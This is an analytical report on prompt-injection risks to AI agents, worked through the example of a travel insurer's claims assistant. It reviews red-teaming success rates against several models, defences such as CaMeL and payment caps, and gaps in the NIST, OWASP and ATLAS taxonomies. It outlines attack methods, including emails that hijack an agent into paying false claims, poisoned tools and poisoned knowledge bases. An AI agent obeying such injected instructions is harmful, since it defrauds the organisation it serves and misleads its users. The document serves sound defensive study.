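Leading models have improved a great deal since the January 2025 test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which is more than most real attackers would know.

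No model resisted every attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks which beat stronger models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. An insurer that chooses a cheaper, weaker model may therefore face attacks developed against stronger ones.

The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 includes clumsy attempts. On a benchmark of very strong attacks by Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the competition, the same model failed 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. All of these figures are correct, but a manager who saw only the 0.5% would feel much safer than one who saw only the 63%.

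How well a model resists attack also depends on its task. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test. When it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

Later results are much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that on a Gray Swan test allowing 15 attempts, attackers had a success rate of 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. In web browsing, their success rate against Opus 5 alone was 3.7%. With two added layers, one that scans incoming data and one that blocks dangerous actions, the rate was zero across 129 scenarios.

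A test in which no attack succeeds can still be misleading. A company that Anthropic hired ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Opus 5 with similar layers in Claude Code, and no attack worked. If those 720 runs were independent, the true success rate for attacks of that kind would probably be below about 0.4%, but this estimate doesn't cover other kinds of attack. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) describes an attack designed for this product that succeeded 60–80% of the time in a small test. That result is closer to what the insurer would face from someone specifically after its money.

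The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that defenders may only ever be able to make prompt injection rarer or less harmful. This was the prevailing view among security researchers in July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). It still seems right for the insurer, which can reduce hijackings by choosing a resistant model but should plan for a hijacking that succeeds.

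### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

The strongest design keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind that does this. At the insurer it might work as follows:

1. A privileged model reads only the insurer's own instructions and writes a plan: find the claim number and amount, look up the policy, and pay if the policy covers the claim.
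2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the claim number and amount.
3. A program carries out the plan and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the program checks a policy, such as "the bank account must come from the customer's record, never from an email".

A hidden instruction in the email to pay a stranger would fail, because the email can't add a step to the plan and the program won't accept an account number from it. But the attacker could still make the quarantined model report €90 for a €20 receipt. CaMeL protects the sequence of actions better than the facts those actions depend on, so the insurer would still need to check the amount.

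On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than special prompts or filtering the available tools, though agents finished somewhat fewer tasks. The main obstacle is availability. SC Media's sponsored article *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* reports that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL when the article was written.

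*Least privilege*, giving the assistant only the permissions its job requires, is easier to apply. The article describes a "Rule of Two", under which an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change something outside itself. The insurer's assistant does all three, because it reads emails, looks up policies and makes payments. The insurer could move payments to a separate program that accepts only a claim number and an amount below €100. Attackers who hijacked the assistant could still cause false payments, but each would be small and go to an account already on file.

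Ordinary code can also check what leaves the system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks from a program that learned from its failures. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets. Only checking the finished replies with application code prevented leaks, with none in 15,000 attacks. This is good evidence for checking replies for known passwords or policy numbers, but weaker evidence for using such checks to catch false payments, since no fixed piece of text marks a payment as false.

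Human approval works best when it is limited to a few important actions. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic recognises "approval fatigue", in which people who get constant requests stop reading them carefully. Technical limits on an agent's access to files and network connections reduce the number of requests, because the agent can work within those limits without asking.

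The reviewer also has to see the action itself, because a user may learn little from an agent's summary. In the competition, the 8,648 successful attacks generally had to hide the hijacking from the user in the agent's final reply as well as cause the harm. The insurer's approval screen should therefore appear before the payment is made and take the amount and account from the payment request itself.

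### Do direct and indirect prompt injection share a defence?

OWASP puts direct and indirect prompt injection in one entry, LLM01, while NIST gives them separate numbers. NIST's distinction matters when the insurer chooses defences, because threats in the same category don't always have the same defences. In the direct case below, a customer attacks the website assistant. In the indirect case, an outsider plants instructions in a document that the assistant reads for a customer.

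| Defence | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and model training | Help until the attacker adapts | Help until the attacker adapts |
| Suspending the user's account | Stops that account | Punishes the victim |
| Separating instructions from data | Helps little if the system trusts the customer's request | Helps greatly |
| Asking the user for approval | Useless, because the attacker approves | Helps if the user sees the real action |
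| Limits on tools and payments | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage |

Vassilev and colleagues note that developers can adapt many defences against direct injection for use against indirect injection. Tests of the direct form show a similar gap between the success rates of old and adaptive attacks. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, but the strongest adaptive attack succeeded on 11.5%.

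The other defences depend on whose instructions the system trusts. CaMeL assumes that the user's request is legitimate, so it can't protect the insurer from a customer whose request is the attack. NIST's distinction by the attacker's access is therefore more useful than OWASP's single entry for choosing these defences. The single entry is enough for a payment cap, which works whoever the attacker is.

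The insurer can sometimes choose which column applies. The claims assistant could treat a customer's email as instructions, since the customer is using the service. If the insurer instead builds the assistant to treat every email as data and to take instructions only from staff, separating instructions from data will also protect the insurer against its customers.

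## How well the categories cover known attacks

The travel insurer can only match defences to threats on its list, so it needs to know which threats the list leaves out. People use "gap" for three different problems, and each needs a different fix.

NIST's 2025 index has a numbered category for an injected email that makes the claims assistant leak a file, but no good match for one that makes it pay a false claim. This gap differs from a deliberate exclusion, such as NIST's decision to leave malicious libraries to other standards.

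In ATLAS's Cost Harvesting technique, an attacker runs up the victim's computing bills. PromptRiskDB's *AI Security Reference*, a website that republishes ATLAS's data, lists two of its subtypes as only "feasible", meaning that they have worked in research but have not been observed in a real attack. These entries may be useful early warnings, but a team with little time could reasonably leave them until later.

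A category can be too broad to guide action. Prompt injection is a single entry on OWASP's LLM list, but CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* lists more than 220 methods. A tester who tried three of them could mark the OWASP entry as finished. CrowdStrike sells security products and has a reason to make the problem look complicated, but the finer list would help someone who writes test prompts. It would not help a manager who sets a cap on payments, because the cap works against all of them.

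"Coverage" can also mean whether defenders would notice an attack, and a full chart of categories can hide weaknesses in detection. In a study of attacks on ordinary computer networks by Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, MITRE found that a company could appear to cover most of the group's techniques and still miss particular ways of carrying them out.

Links between catalogues can also make coverage look better than it is. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) analysed 333 ATT&CK techniques, of which MITRE links 33 to ATLAS. The researchers matched the other 300 to ATLAS's tactics by meaning and labelled those matches as their own inferences. A reader who saw only the chart might think MITRE had linked all 333.

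### Two studies of what ATLAS leaves out

Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, looked in other sources for real threats that ATLAS had missed. They collected attack scenarios from ATLAS, research papers and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures and misuse. They also searched 854 machine-learning code repositories, chosen by reputation, for known software flaws. They and other researchers later published a larger version of the study, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025).

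| | 2022 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| From ATLAS | 15 | 26 |
| From the AI Incident Database | 60 | 12 |
| From research papers | 13 | 55 |
| Stated total | 89 attack scenarios | 93 threats |
| Code repositories | 854 | 854 |

The three parts of the 2022 sample add up to 88, not 89, but this small error matters less than the change in the mix of sources. The AI Incident Database supplied about 68% of the first sample and 13% of the second, while the share from research papers rose from 15% to 59%. Differences between the two sets of results may therefore reflect what researchers prefer to study rather than how attacks changed.

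In 2022 ATLAS was small enough that its coverage of known attacks was easy to assess. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) lists 30 techniques and 15 case studies, and Tidjon and Khomh also used 15 ATLAS scenarios. They found that attacks most often targeted convolutional neural networks, which usually process images, and that TensorFlow, OpenCV and Notebook were among the repositories with the most vulnerabilities. The most common flaws included denial of service and buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it.

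Those flaws are weak evidence of a gap in ATLAS. A buffer overflow is an ordinary programming error, and ATT&CK already covers attackers who exploit such errors. Popular repositories also attract more people looking for bugs, so a long list of known flaws may partly reflect closer inspection. The AI Incident Database includes biased systems and safety failures as well as attacks. Failures that involve no attacker can't show that a catalogue of attacks is incomplete.

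For the 2025 study, Foundjem and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to extract attackers' methods, the weaknesses they exploited and the stage of the system's life from more than 300 papers. The software retrieved passages as evidence for each answer, then joined the results in a graph so that sources could be compared. The researchers grouped 19 stages into five phases, from preparing data to deployment.

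They report three main kinds of threat beyond ATLAS's coverage:

- stealing models through the paid interfaces of commercial language models
- leaking training data that a model has memorised
- "preference-guided" attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly asks a model to compare two attempts and uses its answers to improve the next one

The first two claims are wrong for the editions of late 2025. ATLAS's Exfiltration via AI Inference API covers attackers who use queries to copy a model or recover its training data, and LLM Data Leakage covers private text in a language model's replies. Foundjem and colleagues may have found examples that ATLAS had not recorded, but that doesn't show that ATLAS lacked a category for them.

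The preference-guided attack is a better candidate for a new ATLAS entry. It needs only text, and Foundjem and colleagues warn that larger, better-calibrated models can be more vulnerable because their comparisons are more useful to the attacker. But the attack could fit existing techniques. An older copy of ATLAS kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes attackers who use access to a model to craft harmful inputs and check that they work. The need for a new entry depends on whether defenders would respond differently. The insurer might, because it could stop its receipt classifier from answering questions that compare two images.

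Parts of the 2025 study also appear to rely on old information. Its list of 12 ATLAS tactics omits Privilege Escalation and Credential Access, which MITRE (2026) dates to October 2023, and Command and Control, which it dates to April 2024. The study includes 26 threats from ATLAS, while the September 2025 release has 33 case studies and the November release has 42. The repository count matches the 2022 figure, so the researchers probably kept the same sample.

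Using a language model to extract threats adds another source of error. The researchers ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.4, which allows some randomness, so a second run could produce a different list. The paper also lists GPT-2 as a convolutional network, although it is a transformer. It isn't clear whether a person or the software made this mistake, but it affects the paper's finding about which models attackers target most. A fairer study would have people check a random sample of the extracted threats against the papers they came from, and would compare the results with a dated edition of ATLAS.

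### A check against an outside list

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* sorts attacks into 12 types, which can be used to check the coverage of the other schemes. Judging by the names, NIST's 2025 index has matches for eight of them: model extraction, the gathering of training information, model poisoning, data poisoning, evasion, energy-latency attacks, prompt stealing and prompt injection.

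The other four have no number of their own in NIST's index. Code injection is absent because it is mostly a matter of ordinary software security, which is outside NIST's scope. An intruder's changes to a finished model don't count as poisoning under NIST's definition, which covers only training. A side-channel attack uses physical clues, such as timing or power use, to learn about a model, and the result would probably fall under model extraction in NIST's index.

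*Knowledge poisoning*, which corrupts the material a model consults, is harder to classify. Suppose someone edits a document in the insurer's search index so that it wrongly says the policy covers lost phones. The assistant may then start approving invalid claims, but indirect prompt injection is an awkward label because the edit contains no instruction. MITRE ATLAS has a closer match in *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, which covers false information as well as hidden instructions, as long as the attacker puts them where an agent's tool will fetch them. OWASP's entry on data and model poisoning (LLM05) also covers poisoned documents.

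This test is easy to pass because it uses twelve broad types, and a scheme could pass it while missing many specific attacks. Still, the insurer could make the same comparison for any new list in an afternoon.

### How many techniques attackers have really used

ATLAS's maturity labels should make it possible to separate techniques that criminals have used from those known only from research. The July 2026 data file gives a label for each technique and sub-technique. These are the first seven entries:

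| Entry | Level | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Search Open Technical Databases | Technique | Demonstrated |
| Journals and Conference Proceedings | Sub-technique | Feasible |
| Pre-Print Repositories | Sub-technique | Demonstrated |
| Technical Blogs | Sub-technique | Feasible |
| Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis | Technique | Demonstrated |
| Acquire Public AI Artifacts | Technique | Realized |
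| Datasets | Sub-technique | Demonstrated |

One of the seven is realized, four are demonstrated and two are feasible. All seven concern an attacker's preparations, so these proportions can't be generalized to the whole catalogue, but they show how much a total would depend on the counting rules. "Only in research" describes two of the seven entries if it means feasible, and six if it also includes demonstrations and tests by red teams. Without the sub-techniques, three techniques remain, of which one is realized and two are demonstrated. Anyone who publishes a total should therefore state which release it covers, whether it includes sub-techniques and what "research" means.

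The labels also depend on what investigators can see. ATLAS rates pre-prints as demonstrated and company blogs as feasible, although attackers who read one probably read the other. Reading a public web page leaves the victim little evidence, and people are unlikely to report it as an incident, so "feasible" can describe something that attackers do every day. The label is more informative for conspicuous attacks, such as those that crash a server, because victims would probably have noticed them.

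### Whether the schemes have caught up with agents

Attacks on agents are the hardest for the categories to cover because agents' parts have changed quickly. The table compares OWASP's December 2025 agentic list with the closest ATLAS entries.

| Part of an agent system | OWASP | ATLAS | State of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | Closed in 2025 |
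| Tool registries | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool; AI Agent Tool | Largely closed in 2026 |
| Messages between agents | ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | LLM Prompt Injection, in some cases | OWASP's entry is much more specific |
| Identity | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | ATLAS covers stolen credentials well |
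| Delegated permissions | ASI03; LLM03 Excessive Agency | AI Agent Tool Invocation | ATLAS covers the action better than the question of who authorised it |

MITRE added the memory and credential techniques to ATLAS in September 2025, but that release had nothing specific about poisoned tools. ATLAS now has four separate entries for cases that need different defences.

Suppose an attacker wants to control the insurer's assistant through a currency converter. She could upload a malicious converter to a public registry, which MITRE calls *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*. If the insurer installs it, MITRE classifies the supply-chain compromise as *AI Agent Tool*. She could instead alter a harmless converter that the assistant already uses, for example by changing its description or redirecting its output, which MITRE calls *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*. Or she could corrupt only the exchange rates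 the converter fetches, which is tool data poisoning. Checking a tool before installation could stop the first attack, but the insurer would need to watch for later changes to stop the others.

The entry on publishing tools mentions OpenClaw's hub, which made news in early 2026, so MITRE probably wrote or revised the entry that year. The entry on agent tools cites attackers who stole users' private data through a malicious server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. PromptRiskDB labels its records for both tool poisoning and published tools "realized".

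These additions answer part of Cisco's criticism. Chang and colleagues gave ATLAS a "no" for groups of agents and tools. That rating is now out of date for tools, but more reasonable for groups of agents. ATLAS added a Lateral Movement tactic in October 2025, and its description identifies agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary users. The tactic helps describe an intruder who moves from one agent to another. It fits less exactly for a forged message in which a "fraud-checking agent" clears a false claim, because the attacker may never enter the second system.

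Delegated permissions cause a similar problem. A hijacked assistant can pay a false claim without anyone stealing a password, because it is already authorized to use the payment tool. ATLAS describes Credential Access as stealing account names and passwords, while its description of Privilege Escalation, unchanged since October 2023, mentions system weaknesses, misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. An analyst can record the payment as a tool invocation, but that label doesn't show whether the assistant was acting for a customer, a member of staff or another agent, so the insurer should log that separately. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop also asked for better control of agents' accounts and permissions, and for ways to trace work that passes between agents.

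NIST's own gap will remain until it finishes the draft edition with a separate index for agents.

A taxonomy can also add a category before it lists any defences. PromptRiskDB has no mitigations for tool poisoning or published poisoned tools, despite evidence of real attacks. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, links attacks to defences through the "artifacts" both involve, such as files and network traffic. Its pages for these two techniques and for tool data poisoning have no artifacts yet. The insurer can still use general measures, such as approving tools in advance and limiting what they can reach, but it won't find them by following links from these entries.

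### Why every list misses attacks

An attack has to pass several tests before anyone can add it to a list. Someone must notice it, recognise that AI was involved, disclose it, and provide enough detail for an analyst to classify it. If each stage is expressed as a share of the cases that passed the previous one, the share that reaches the list is

*r* = *n* × *a* × *d* × *c*

where *n* is the share noticed, *a* the share recognised as involving AI, *d* the share disclosed and *c* the share that an analyst can classify.

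Suppose companies suffer 1,000 prompt injections and 1,000 harmful wrong answers in a year. If the four shares for prompt injection are 30%, 50%, 20% and 50%, the list will contain 15 cases. Customers can see a wrong answer, so the shares for wrong answers might be 90%, 80%, 30% and 50%, which gives 108 cases. With these invented numbers, one problem appears seven times as common as the other, although both happen equally often. This may partly explain why OWASP's incident data ranked prompt injection so low and misinformation so high.

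Besides the blind spots in ordinary monitoring, the workshop participants described obstacles at later stages. AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce the attack. The records they need may belong to a model's developer, a cloud company or a reseller, and the victim's contract may not require the supplier to hand them over or even to report an incident. If someone hijacked a model that the insurer rented, the insurer might have only a strange payment and a customer's email as evidence.

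Classification also favours well-documented cases. Anthropic chose the 832 banned accounts in its ATT&CK study because it had enough detail to map their techniques, and left out others it had investigated and banned in the same period. Accounts with detailed records may have been unusually active or careless, so their average number of techniques may be higher than the average for all banned accounts.

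ATLAS's records may show the same effect. In PromptRiskDB's copy, a 2025 incident involving OpenAI's Assistants API has one step and the 2022 attack on PyTorch users has three. An exercise by Brown University researchers has five, and the exercise with the poisoned OpenClaw skill has 11. Four cases can't establish a pattern, but the difference could arise because researchers know everything they did, whereas victims have to reconstruct an attack. If the difference is common, exercises will contribute more techniques per case than incidents do, and the catalogue will lean towards the techniques researchers try.

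In ordinary cybersecurity, the range of attack techniques reported depends heavily on who reports them. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 industry reports from 2022 and 2023. Companies that respond to incidents or manage their clients' security reported two to three times as many different techniques as sources that used only automated data or only public information. Responders can interview staff and examine computers, while automated sensors record only what their makers designed them to detect.

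Each scheme has its own version of this bias. NIST's taxonomy draws heavily on academic papers, which favour attacks researchers can measure. ATLAS depends on organisations willing to share cases, and OWASP's vote depends on what practitioners have heard about. Combining the lists helps only if they miss different attacks. The two coverage studies are limited in a similar way because they could find only published threats.

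Large collections of shared data can reduce the problem. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which works with companies on such projects, analysed more than a million security events to see which ATT&CK techniques occurred in practice. Contributors' data are anonymous, which removes one reason not to share them. A similar project for AI would first need sensors that can recognise attacks such as prompt injection. Otherwise, even a million events could contain very few of them. In September 2026, US Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member board to investigate major cybersecurity and AI incidents. The board might produce fuller accounts of the worst incidents, but not of the small frauds that insurers are more likely to encounter.

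Overlap between two lists can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method to count animals. If list A has *n*₁ attacks, list B has *n*₂ and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

With 40 attacks on one list, 30 on another and 12 on both, the estimated total is 100. The lists together contain 58 different attacks, so about 42 are on neither. The formula assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an attack more likely to appear on the other. Famous attacks usually break that assumption by appearing on both, which makes the number of shared attacks, *m*, too large and both estimates too low.

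### Whether a taxonomy helps people find threats

Asking practitioners avoids some of these problems, because people may tell a researcher about an incident their employer would never publish. But the answers depend on who takes part. Microsoft's 2020 survey covered only 28 businesses, when few companies used language models. More than 400 people attended NIST's 2026 workshop on AI incidents, which gives its list of problems more weight, though attendees are probably more concerned about such incidents than most people. Neither source shows how often teams use ATLAS, NIST's index or OWASP's lists. In a good survey, researchers would ask teams which list they opened during their last security review and what they changed as a result, since many people have heard of a list without using it.

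Some practitioners think the schemes help. The software consultancy Thoughtworks, in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), reports that without a shared vocabulary, its teams often saw people overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise. It placed ATLAS in the "Assess" category of its technology guide. This experience is useful, but Thoughtworks did not compare teams that used ATLAS with similar teams that didn't. A company that adopts a taxonomy may also hire better testers or give them more time, and either could lead it to find more threats.

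The number of threats listed would be a poor way to compare a team that uses a taxonomy with one that doesn't, because a team with a list of 170 entries can easily write down 170 threats, most of which may not apply to its system. It would be better to measure how many real weaknesses each team finds per day of work, how serious they are and how many of its warnings turn out to be false. The team without a taxonomy should get the same amount of time and a plain diagram of the system, so that any difference comes from the categories.

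MITRE has begun work that could make part of this easier to measure. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that imitate an attacker, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot, and that let testers switch between models. MITRE plans to release the code and connect it to Caldera, its attack-simulation tool. The insurer could run the same attack before and after its analysts adopt ATLAS and record whether they notice it, how long they take and whether they identify the right cause.
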